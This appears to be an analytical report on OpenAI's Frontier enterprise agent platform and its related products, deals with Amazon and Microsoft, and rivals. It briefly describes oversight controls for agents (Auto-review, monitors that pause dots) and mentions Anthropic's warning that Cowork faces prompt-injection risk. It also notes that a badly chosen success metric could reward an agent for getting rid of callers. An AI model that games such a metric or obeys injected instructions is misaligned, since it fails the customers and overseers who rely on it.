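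Salesforce has since made it easier for people to use its data without opening its screens. On AWS's product page, Joe Inzerillo, a Salesforce president, recommends Headless 360, which lets customers combine OpenAI's models with Salesforce's data, workflows and controls. "Headless" software is software that other programs use directly, without its normal interface.

On December 2, Salesforce also introduced ChatGPTforce, a plugin that connects its CRM to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. A salesperson can use the plugin to plan a meeting or update a list of likely sales by talking to ChatGPT, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Salesforce already had similar plugins for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude.

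This concedes much of the argument about interfaces, but not the one about licenses. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, said that a company's existing permissions and controls still apply when people use the plugins. If so, the salesperson presumably still needs a paid Salesforce account. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts the same day that the seats customers buy for their employees are "durable".

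Workday, which sells software for human resources and finance, has taken a similar path. In October it made Sana, an AI interface it had bought for about $1.1 billion, the front page of its platform. It also launched agents that handle routine work in the background. Riley (2026), in *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*, also reports that Workday bought ConductorOne, which manages agents' identities, and agreed with Anthropic to combine Claude with Workday's own agents and data. Workday seems to accept that some customers will use another company's model, while trying to keep control of what agents may do with payroll and personnel records.

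### How the software companies have fared

As the sell-off continued, the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. The index began to recover in late June, and by October 6 it was up 5% for the year, after its best quarter since 2020. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%.

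Jose attributed the recovery to strong results and to partnerships between software companies and AI labs. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said the predicted collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected.

Not all software companies shared in the recovery. Herbert (2026), in a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, reported in late November that the software index had slipped slightly below its level at the start of the year during a wider fall in technology shares. The security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were up 89% and 72%, and Microsoft had recovered. But Salesforce and Adobe had each lost more than 30% since January, and Intuit had lost 58%. Intuit was one of the first six companies to adopt Frontier, so adopting agents early did not reassure investors about its own products.

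Salesforce's and Workday's sales seem to be holding up much better than their share prices. In the quarter that Salesforce reported on December 2, its revenue grew 13% to $11.63 billion. Part of this growth may come from acquisitions, since Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the customer-service company Fin during the quarter. Its shares still fell more than 10% in late trading because it forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter.

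Workday's revenue grew 11.2% to $2.705 billion in the quarter ending October 31, but its shares fell by more than 7% after a disappointing forecast. New contracts for its AI products were worth nearly $150 million a year, more than three times as much as in the same quarter of 2025, but only about 1.5% of its annual subscription revenue. In September, the company announced that it would cut about 2.5% of its staff.

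These results are strong evidence against February's most dramatic prediction, that companies would quickly stop renting business software. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies will cut seats, because customers usually buy licenses for several years at a time, and Benioff said Salesforce had lengthened its contracts across the board. If every customer had a three-year contract, a third of them renewed each year, and each cut its licenses by 30% when it renewed, the vendor would lose only 10% of its license revenue in the first year. New products or higher prices could easily offset that loss.

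The fear that companies will write their own software may also return. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Jose that AI coding may become a bigger threat to traditional software firms in the second half of 2027, when more data centers will be running.

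## Who installs Frontier, and whose cloud does it run on?

Before the refund agent can handle its first ticket, someone has to connect the office-supplies firm's CRM to its billing software, find out when the 30-day refund period starts, set the $200 limit and collect old cases for testing. The firm's own programmers may never have done this kind of work, so OpenAI sells help with the setup along with the software. It sends its own engineers, has recruited large consulting firms, and in May 2026 set up a separate company for the same purpose.

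### What forward deployed engineers do

OpenAI borrowed the job of forward deployed engineer (FDE) from Palantir. An FDE alternates between a customer's team and the vendor's own product team. Until 2016, Palantir employed more FDEs than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). OpenAI started its FDE group in 2025 with two people and had about 140 by August 2026, according to *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), an interview with the group's head, Colin Jarvis.

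In *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for London, OpenAI makes the engineer responsible for a project from the first discussions to production, meaning daily use. At the office-supplies firm, the engineer might spend the first week with the clerks and learn that they count the 30 days from delivery, which the written policy doesn't mention. She and the firm would then agree on a first version that handles damaged goods up to $200 and leaves everything else to people. After that she would build the connections, test the agent on 200 old requests, and let it handle one ticket in ten before it took on the rest.

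Jarvis described a project in Japan, where OpenAI is helping a customer move old applications to newer technology. Moving one of these systems can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what a successful move would require, the next turning their answers into tests, and another writing the new code. Engineers generally spend about half their time at the customer's site, though in Japan the share is about 80%.

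A team usually has one to five FDEs and stays for months or years, according to Zhao (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. BBVA's staff had already spent months on a credit-risk tool when an FDE advised the bank to add agents to it that check other agents' output. The bank reported a large gain in accuracy, but it is also an investor in OpenAI's deployment business.

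The engineers' work also helps OpenAI improve its models. In the Japanese project, a model kept making simple mistakes when it translated programs from COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use, into the newer language Java. Jarvis said his team describes such a weakness to the researchers as a type of task that needs more training data, not just as one customer's problem. If the researchers add that data, a later model should make fewer of these mistakes for everyone, including competitors of the customer that helped pay for the improvement.

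OpenAI builds some lessons into software instead. Another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, describes turning "raw customer signal" into repeatable patterns and products. If ten customers need the same connection to a billing system, OpenAI can build it once and include it in the product.

### The Frontier Alliances

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms, which it called the Frontier Alliances. Each firm is setting up a dedicated practice and training staff whom OpenAI will certify. In return, OpenAI gives the firms technical help, information about its plans, and access to its product and research teams.

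McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) mainly advise a company's leaders on where to start and how to change the way the company divides work and authority among its staff. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, then connect Frontier to the customer's data and software. Accenture offers to help run the system long term, and Capgemini offers to set up the processes that keep agents running consistently.

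If the office-supplies firm hired all of these companies, McKinsey might advise it to start with refunds and decide what the clerks should do with the time they save. Accenture would match customer numbers in the CRM with account numbers in the billing software. OpenAI's engineers would work alongside both. In practice the roles overlap, because McKinsey and BCG also build AI systems through their technical arms, QuantumBlack and BCG X.

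Dresser told CNBC that the consulting firms already had deep relationships with the companies OpenAI wanted to reach, and that demand was too large for any single firm to meet, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. The relationships probably mattered more, because a bank that has used Accenture for twenty years will take its recommendation more seriously than a sales call from a company it barely knows.

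But all four consultants already had agreements with OpenAI's rivals, as Quinn notes in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*. They also install software from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow. In *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, Kahn (2026) expected friction with those companies if the consultants promoted Frontier to the same clients. A client should therefore ask which other vendors its adviser works with, and whether choosing one of them would earn the adviser more.

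OpenAI later added more partners. By July it had committed $150 million to a partner network that included BCG, Accenture and another consulting firm, Bain & Company, according to Zhao.

### The OpenAI Deployment Company

On May 11, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that places forward deployed engineers (FDEs) in other organizations. OpenAI owns a majority of the business and controls it. The other 19 partners are investment firms, consultancies and system integrators (companies that connect software from different suppliers). The investment firm TPG leads the group, and McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company have also invested.

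The Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion, which it planned to spend on growth and acquisitions. It began by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 specialists, whose clients had included Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. A typical project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and staff then help select a few workflows, and the engineers build, test and deploy systems for those workflows.

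OpenAI did not say that these projects would use Frontier. It described engineers connecting "OpenAI models" to customers' data, tools and controls, and used the name Frontier only when referring to its Alliance partners. A customer could therefore hire the Deployment Company and get agents that don't use Frontier.

In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, an applied-AI firm whose founders came from Palantir. The companies did not disclose the price, and the deal needed regulatory approval. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that the purchase would bring the total number of FDEs into the hundreds, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, wrote that Northslope alone would add hundreds. Axios' account fits better with Ojstersek's figure of about 200 people at the Deployment Company in August, though that count may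 not include Northslope's staff.

Zhao reported that the new company was still choosing its first customers in July and planned to favor businesses with a long relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI was lending it some in-house FDEs. Jarvis wants to keep the in-house group fairly small and focused on lessons for products and research, while the Deployment Company grows to meet customer demand.

### Is this a product or a consulting business?

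Dina wrote that OpenAI wants "the work that once belonged to consultants". Orosz noticed in 2025 that some companies treated FDEs as technical consultants, and that the two jobs could be hard to tell apart. The difference matters commercially because a software company can sell another copy of a finished product at little extra cost, while a consulting firm needs more people to take on more projects.

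OpenAI's own numbers show the limit. Its in-house group and the Deployment Company had about 340 people between them in August, or fewer if the counts overlap. Suppose all 340 were engineers who worked in teams of three and finished each project in six months:

**340 ÷ 3 × 2 ≈ 227 projects a year**

The Deployment Company's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. At that rate, completing one project for each would take almost nine years. More than a million businesses use OpenAI's products. OpenAI therefore needs either many more people, which is why it works with consulting firms, or a product that requires less help.

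Jarvis replies that FDEs should make themselves obsolete. If a customer needs them again for the same problem, the FDEs usually haven't fully solved it. OpenAI also wants its engineers to turn what works into tools others can reuse, so the tenth refund agent should take less effort to build than the first.

Salesforce and its rivals rely on consulting firms too, but their customers mostly buy a finished product and pay someone to adapt it. OpenAI's spokesperson said in February that engineers would probably have to custom-build much of Frontier's integration. By that description, buying early Frontier was more like hiring consultants than buying ordinary CRM software.

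Whether it stays that way depends on how much engineering time each new deployment takes, which OpenAI has not published. Its engineering teams are growing rapidly, but that could be because it is serving more customers or because it is spending more time on each. OpenAI has a reason to finish deployments quickly, since it earns money from its models after the engineers leave, but the Deployment Company's investors will presumably want that company to keep selling projects.

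Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a different criticism. He said AI labs have the technical skill but lack access to boards and senior executives, and cannot hold deep discussions about transforming a business. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. The reply is not very convincing, because Dresser had cited the consultants' relationships with large companies as a reason for the alliances.

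OpenAI's rivals have also concluded that customers need help. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the labs' engineering teams, describes Ode, a services firm with about 160 engineers that was formed by Anthropic and investors. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports a $1 billion investment by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in its own organization of forward deployed engineers. The need for engineers is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to Frontier.

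### What Amazon agreed to

On February 27, four days after the consulting alliances, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon that covered Frontier, computer chips, a new product for developers and a very large investment.

AWS would become the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier. OpenAI could still sell Frontier directly, but no other outside cloud company could distribute it. Many large companies have committed to spending a certain amount with AWS. Buying through AWS appeals to customers partly because OpenAI products can count towards that commitment and because they can avoid negotiating with a new supplier.

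Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that included OpenAI going public or reaching milestones not disclosed in securities filings, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal*. Amazon would no longer have to invest the $35 billion if the two companies ended their collaboration agreement.

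OpenAI in turn agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS. It committed to use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium AI chips for Frontier and other work. Data-center capacity is often measured by the electricity it needs, and 2 gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Amazon's investment could thus come back to it as payments for computing. InfoQ reported that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were concerned about such circular financing. The possible payments, among other things, gave Amazon good reason to sign regardless of demand for Frontier, so the deal is poor evidence of that demand. VentureBeat reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said many customers were eager to run services based on OpenAI's models on AWS, but this claim is about demand for the models rather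 than for Frontier.

The two companies also planned to build a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a hosted environment that runs programs and keeps information between requests. OpenAI expected it to launch within a few months.

### Stateless and stateful

Suppose a customer asks for a $450 refund on a broken desk. On Monday the agent checks whether she qualifies and asks a supervisor to approve the payment. On Tuesday, after the supervisor agrees, it pays her.

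| Stage | Stateless API | Stateful runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: check the claim | The firm's program sends the model the ticket, order and refund policy. The model recommends a $450 refund. | The program sends the same material. The model gives the same answer, and the runtime saves the case. |
| Overnight | The firm's own software has to store the case. | The runtime stores it. |
| Tuesday: pay the refund | The program sends all the material again, with Monday's answer and the approval. | The program sends the approval and a case number. The runtime supplies the rest. |

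If the firm's program sent only the word "approved" through the stateless API on Tuesday, the model would have no information about the customer, the desk or the amount, so the firm's programmers have to write software that stores and resends these details. They also have to decide what happens if the billing software fails halfway through, so that the agent does not pay twice when it resumes.

OpenAI promised to take over much of this work in *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The runtime would carry forward what OpenAI calls "working context" from one day to the next, including the agent's history, the state of its tools and tasks, and the limits on its identity and permissions.

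The model is probably the same in both cases. Its weights do not change overnight, and on Tuesday it may well receive almost the same text either way. A stateful runtime mainly changes who stores that text and sends it to the model.

### Why Microsoft cared about the difference

This distinction had large commercial consequences because Microsoft had exclusive rights to the stateless side. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would remain the only cloud provider for stateless APIs that give access to OpenAI's models. Azure would also host any stateless requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon.

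Amazon could not sell access to OpenAI's models the way Microsoft did. But a runtime that kept an agent's memory and permissions was a different kind of product, so Amazon and OpenAI could build one without changing Microsoft's contract. Microsoft also had a financial reason to accept this, because OpenAI gave it a share of the revenue from partnerships with other clouds.

The statement made it less clear where Frontier runs. Microsoft and OpenAI said that OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier", would stay on Azure. InfoQ reported that customers who bought Frontier through AWS would run its models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, while direct customers would use Azure. VentureBeat reported that the whole application would run on AWS for customers who bought it there, but also that Frontier itself would remain on Azure.

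These accounts would be consistent if Frontier's dashboard and settings ran on Azure while a customer's agents, and the models they use, ran on AWS. OpenAI has not published a diagram that confirms this, so a company with strict rules about where its data goes should ask separately about the application, the models, the agents' working files and their memories.

The distinction between stateless and stateful lost most of its contractual importance within two months. On April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. The products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, now with a cap on the total.

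Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, wrote that the change gave OpenAI Microsoft's official permission to use other clouds, and that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. In the April announcement, the companies did not mention Frontier or say whether the new terms affected Amazon's exclusive right to distribute it. Microsoft's permission would not by itself release OpenAI from a promise to Amazon.

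### What arrived on Amazon Bedrock

The day after the Microsoft announcement, OpenAI (2026) introduced its models, Codex, and Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents on AWS's Bedrock. All three began in limited preview, an early version for selected customers.

The models and Codex left that stage in June, when Amazon (2026) made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex more widely available. Amazon made the GPT-5.6 models generally available in July and added GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers can use Astra on Bedrock without sharing their data with OpenAI, which may matter to a bank that has agreed to let Amazon, but not OpenAI, handle its records.

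Managed Agents has taken longer. AWS' product page still listed it as a preview in November. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) described it as in public preview, so more customers could try it than in April, but Amazon had not yet fully released it. Letting such a product pay refunds unattended would carry some risk for a company, because providers often change previews and promise less support for them.

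Managed Agents combines OpenAI's models with the Codex harness. The agents run by default on Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon platform that also supports other companies' models. Each agent has its own AWS identity, keeps memory between sessions and logs every action.

Managed Agents is very similar to the stateful runtime that OpenAI described in February. OpenAI and AWS developed both jointly, and both keep context and permissions across long tasks and work with AgentCore inside a customer's AWS environment. Managed Agents also appeared within the promised "few months". It is probably that runtime, or at least its first commercial version, although the companies did not use the name "Stateful Runtime Environment" when they introduced it and have not publicly said that it replaced the earlier plan.

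### Can a company buy Frontier through Amazon?

Managed Agents covers much of what Frontier's agent execution layer does, and AgentCore adds some tools for evaluating agents and controlling what they can access. But neither OpenAI nor AWS has described Managed Agents as including Frontier's shared business context or a dashboard for all of a company's agents. The office-supplies firm could build its refund agent with Managed Agents, but it would still need another place to record that the 30 days start at delivery.

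There is no clear public evidence that customers can buy Frontier itself through AWS, nine months after OpenAI announced the arrangement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, published on November 9, lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex and dots as part of what customers get, but not Frontier. On December 1, OpenAI described its models, Codex, Managed Agents and ChatGPT Enterprise as available through AWS, but again did not list Frontier.

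Some customers may still have bought Frontier through Amazon. OpenAI sells the platform through its sales team, and AWS could be arranging private contracts for large customers. But while Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier is well documented, customers' ability to order it through AWS is not.

OpenAI has meanwhile put other products on cloud marketplaces, launching offers with AWS, Oracle and Google Cloud in 2026, according to Haranas's *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (2026). Amazon also works with other AI companies. On December 1 it released a preview of Claude Managed Agents, a similar service built by Anthropic, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Customers pay for the Claude models and AWS resources their agents use, with no extra charge for the service.

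On the same day, OpenAI and AWS announced a joint forward deployed engineering program, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI's engineers may therefore work on site even with customers who build agents with Amazon's ready-made runtime.

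## What has happened to Frontier since the launch?

When OpenAI launched Frontier in February 2026, it promised to open the platform to more customers within a few months. By December 5, no public price had turned up, and neither had an announcement of general availability, the stage at which any customer can buy a finished product with normal support. OpenAI may have let in more customers through its sales team without announcing it, so the limited release could have already ended.

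OpenAI has not dropped Frontier, though. On June 30, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* that HP was expanding its use of the platform in customer service, software development, employee workflows and internal operations. Dresser had not mentioned HP, an early adopter, in her April note.

### What the product page offers now

The product page was still online in November. It lists three kinds of work for Frontier. "AI teammates" help a person or team with jobs like data analysis, financial forecasting and software engineering. Agents for "business processes" run a whole procedure, such as customer support or procurement, across several systems of record. The refund agent would belong in this group. "Strategic projects" involve several departments and need specialist knowledge.

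The page's text includes no price or information on who can buy Frontier. It directs companies to an Enterprise Frontier Program, in which engineers from the OpenAI Deployment Company join the customer's team. Together they design the system, set up its governance and run the agents in daily use. The customer's staff are then supposed to extend the work themselves. This is close to the mix of products and custom engineering that OpenAI's spokesperson described in February.

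OpenAI also lists what customers in five industries have done with AI. One is a bank whose AI-based back office handles hundreds of millions of events a year. OpenAI describes these customers as "applying AI to core operations" and does not attribute any of their results to Frontier.

### The plan of April 2026

On April 8, two months after the launch, Dresser wrote that companies were struggling with how to use AI across the whole business and how to make it part of each employee's day. Frontier was OpenAI's answer to the first problem, as the layer that governs all of a company's agents. For the second, OpenAI was building a "superapp", a single application where employees would work with agents throughout the day. It would combine ChatGPT, Codex and a browser that agents can operate.

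At the office-supplies firm, a clerk might ask the superapp why a customer's refund had not arrived. Frontier would supply the customer's records, and its permission settings would determine whether the clerk's agent could open the billing software. The clerk might never know that Frontier was involved. The firm's administrators would use Frontier directly, and they could set an agent's limits once instead of in every application.

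Dresser expected the superapp to be easy to introduce because ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and most employees would already know how it worked. Frontier lacked this advantage, since each customer first had to connect its own systems. She also wrote that companies were tired of separate AI products that "don't talk to each other and just create chaos". OpenAI released four more products for workplace agents over the next six months, and it is fair to judge them by whether they work together.

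### Workspace agents, for teams

OpenAI introduced workspace agents on April 22, two weeks after Dresser's note. They are meant for work that teams do repeatedly. They developed out of GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users could already make, but can keep working in the cloud after the user has left. They can run on a schedule or answer requests in Slack.

OpenAI gave examples of agents that its own staff use. One compares employees' software requests with the list of approved tools and files an IT ticket when necessary. Another checks possible suppliers for signs of financial trouble or exposure to sanctions. The accounting team's agent prepares parts of the month-end close and documents its inputs and totals so that an accountant can check them.

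The people who do the work can also build the agent. Ankur Bhatt, who works on AI engineering at the software company Rippling, said in the announcement that a sales consultant there had built and tested an agent without an engineering team. Administrators at large companies have to enable workspace agents first, but smaller companies can start by themselves because ChatGPT Business is a self-serve plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* help page. The office-supplies firm could plausibly have a first version of its refund agent within days, though connecting the billing software might take longer.

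Workspace agents were free until May 6, when OpenAI began charging for them in credits, its unit for metered use. OpenAI has since moved them from a research preview to general availability on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. Administrators can also suspend an agent that causes trouble.

A workspace agent with its own account and a regular job is much like a simple AI coworker. But OpenAI did not announce a shared business context for workspace agents. The people who build the refund agent and the sales agent each choose their own connections and instructions, so the two agents can still apply different rules for when a refund period starts. OpenAI also did not offer a way to bring in agents made by other vendors.

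### ChatGPT Work, for one person's project

OpenAI released a first version of its superapp on July 9. It introduced ChatGPT Work and merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, called it OpenAI's "long-awaited super app". OpenAI also began to retire Atlas, the separate browser in Frontier's launch diagram.

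ChatGPT Work is for an individual who wants a finished piece of work. For example, a finance employee could ask why last month's spending differed from the budget. The agent would divide the job into steps, collect figures from connected applications and return a spreadsheet or slides, working for several hours if necessary. It can also repeat a task, such as updating a meeting agenda every week using new Slack messages. On a desktop computer, it can click and type in the user's own programs.

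The user decides what the agent can open and when it must ask permission. OpenAI's Auto-review checks important actions before the agent takes them. Administrators can restrict plugins, network access and sensitive actions. They can also cap spending for a group or a person, which is useful because long projects use more of a plan's allowance. OpenAI first released ChatGPT Work on the web to Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and promised Plus and Business access within days. In the desktop app, it made ChatGPT Work available on every plan, including the free one.

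This was the half of Dresser's plan that employees would see. OpenAI did not mention Frontier in the announcement, and said that ChatGPT Work's security, privacy and management built on ChatGPT Enterprise. A company could therefore adopt the superapp without Frontier.

### Presence, for large volumes of similar requests

On July 22 OpenAI introduced Presence, a managed product for companies whose agents handle many similar requests and could do harm by getting them wrong. Typical jobs are billing problems, insurance claims and employees' IT requests. The agents communicate by voice or chat. At launch, BBVA was exploring voice support for its customers in Mexico, and the technology group SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese.

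Presence is in what OpenAI calls "limited general availability". A company has to apply, and OpenAI considers whether the work is suitable, whether the company is ready and whether enough people are available to install it. OpenAI or a partner leads each deployment and sets the price for each customer.

OpenAI has published the usual steps of a deployment, but it has not done so in as much detail for Frontier. Suppose the office-supplies firm wants an agent to answer calls from customers who think they paid an invoice twice.

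1. The firm and the engineers choose the job and agree on what counts as success. They might require the agent to identify real double payments correctly and pass every disputed case to a clerk. Counting only shorter calls as success would reward the agent for getting rid of people.

2. The engineers connect the phone system and billing software. They also set the agent's policies and permissions, including how it verifies a caller before it discusses an account and when it transfers the call.

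3. The firm and OpenAI complete a security, privacy and legal review. They settle which data the agent can read, what it logs, how it masks card numbers, and where and for how long the records stay. Since this review comes after the connections in OpenAI's list, the firm would be wise to use test accounts until it is finished.

4. The team runs simulated calls. Some should be easy, and some should be traps, such as two invoices for the same amount that belong to two different orders. The firm then carries out acceptance tests, in which it decides whether the agent meets the standard from step 1. If that standard was vague, this decision will be too.

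5. The agent starts with a limited share of real calls. The team watches the results before adding more, and can go back to the old arrangement if something goes wrong.

6. The team studies the calls that went badly. It might find that many callers had seen a temporary hold on their card and mistaken it for a second payment. Codex could propose a new explanation for these callers, which the team would test and approve before release.

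Most of the work happens before the agent speaks to a real customer. OpenAI warns that a Presence agent does not become ready for production "simply by ingesting documents". Its model can process a refund policy in seconds, but people still have to agree on what the agent may do and check whether it stays within those limits.

Presence therefore shares Frontier's ideas of limited access, evaluation and improvement, but for a narrower set of jobs. OpenAI said in its announcement that Presence grew out of years of customer deployments. It did not mention the Frontier platform there, so it is unclear whether the two share software.

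### Dots, from personal assistant to specialist

OpenAI announced dots at its developer conference on September 29. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an ordinary dot as a personal agent with its own cloud computer. It learns its owner's preferences, can use more than 4,000 applications and answers in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. It also looks for work that nobody has assigned. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval to send it.

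When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it can only read from the owner's applications and cannot send messages or change records. At other times, Auto-review must approve any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot.

*OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) treated dots mainly as a competitor to Meta's personal agent, but OpenAI also previewed "specialist dots", which are much closer to Frontier. An employer gives a specialist dot its own identity and credentials for one defined job, which is almost exactly what OpenAI called an AI coworker in February. According to Riley, OpenAI had tried specialist dots internally on work that included procurement and invoice processing. Customers start with small pilots, and OpenAI's engineers help them decide what each agent is responsible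 for.

Ordinary dots spread to more ChatGPT plans in just over two months. They were first available on the Pro and Business Premium plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used it. On December 2 OpenAI added dots to ChatGPT Plus at no extra cost. They are now also available on both Business plans and switched on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The wider release did not cover specialist dots.

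### How the products compare

The table leaves out ChatGPT Work, which is part of the ordinary ChatGPT plans. The Plus price comes from *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026).

| | Frontier | Workspace agents | Presence | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Large companies | Teams on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | Large companies with many similar requests | Individuals and companies; employers for specialist dots |
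| Builder | Customer's staff with OpenAI's or partners' engineers | Employees, with help from ChatGPT | OpenAI's engineers or partners, with the customer | The user; employer and OpenAI's engineers for specialist dots |
| Availability | Limited at launch; no general release found | General | Limited general availability, not self-serve | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise; specialist dots in pilots |
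| Price | Not public | Credits | Set for each customer | Included in plans, such as Plus at $20 a month; no price found for specialist dots |
| Documented controls | Agent identities, permissions and logs, in outline | Application and action settings, approvals, logs and suspension | Policies, approvals, simulations, staged release and rollback | Reading only during unprompted work, action review, monitoring |

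The products that need engineers are also the ones with restricted access or no public price. Frontier's slow release may therefore have more to do with the kind of work it is for than with Frontier itself. A company can let employees experiment with a personal assistant much sooner than it can let an agent handle insurance claims.

### Has OpenAI delivered Frontier in parts?

OpenAI has since released much of what it described in February, under other names. Specialist dots have their own identities, Presence has tests and a process for approving changes, and workspace agents give administrators logs and an off switch. On September 10, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service for developers that runs agents in OpenAI's cloud. The agents can work with files and code, continue for days and give parts of a job to other agents. The service closely resembles Frontier's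 agent execution layer, but any technical connection between them is speculation.

Releasing the pieces separately makes sense because the office-supplies firm may want help with refunds this year but not a platform for a hundred agents. If OpenAI later connects the products, the firm could get much of Frontier without buying it as one system.

Frontier's main idea was to connect a company's agents. At the launch, Simo said she dreamed of one platform to create and manage all of an organization's agents, according to Fortune. But OpenAI describes Presence as separate from workspace agents and says customers cannot create both kinds of agent in the same interface. Microsoft is also working with OpenAI to let companies manage specialist dots in Microsoft's Agent 365. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, has a heading for the Agent 365 plan but none for Frontier.

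A firm that used all three might have to check three places to find out which of its agents can issue refunds. Dresser said customers were tired of this problem. There is also no finished product that gives all these agents shared business context. OpenAI seems to know this, since it is reportedly working on Athena, a platform for business definitions.

### Or have the newer products overtaken it?

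There is more evidence for this explanation, at least in terms of what a company can buy. Workspace agents and dots are available on ordinary plans. Presence has restrictions, but it has a published deployment process and a help page on how to get access. OpenAI did not mention Frontier when it announced workspace agents, ChatGPT Work or Presence, and Frontier's product page does not name any of the three. If OpenAI saw Frontier as the foundation of these products, it would normally tell customers so.

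The newer, more specific products also cover jobs that OpenAI still advertises for Frontier. ChatGPT Work analyzes data and helps with forecasts, Presence does customer support, and OpenAI has tried specialist dots in procurement.

OpenAI now also describes ChatGPT in terms closer to those Simo used for Frontier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) described ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate", open to 1.2 billion weekly users. *Vibe Check*, Shipper's (2026) review of the same event, concluded that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become an operating system for work, with documents, slides and agents in one place.

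HP's expansion is the best evidence against dismissing Frontier. HP expanded after workspace agents had launched, so it evidently still had a use for the larger platform, but OpenAI had not yet released Presence and dots. Frontier also has one advertised function that the newer products do not clearly replace, managing agents from other vendors, though there is little public evidence for it.

Most likely, Frontier has become an engineering program for large customers, while ChatGPT and Presence have taken over most of its role as a product. A company with a few well-defined jobs for agents has little reason to wait for it. Frontier could still be worth asking about for a company with hundreds of agents from several vendors, because OpenAI has not shown that its newer products can manage them all together.

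## How did Frontier fit into OpenAI's competition with Anthropic?

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, was OpenAI's strongest rival for business customers when Frontier launched. Axios described Frontier as a move to compete with Anthropic and Google, which had better reputations for winning over large companies. Anthropic had introduced an agent for office work less than four weeks earlier, and released a new flagship model on the same day as Frontier.

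### The weeks around the launch

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on January 12, 2026. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, change and create files in it. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives the example of turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude plans the job, works through it and asks before taking a significant action. Anthropic warned that Claude might delete files if it misunderstood an instruction, and that prompt injection was still a risk.

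Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which customers had quickly started using for other work. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because an agent that can run code can do almost any task on a computer. Cowork offered much the same abilities to people who don't program.

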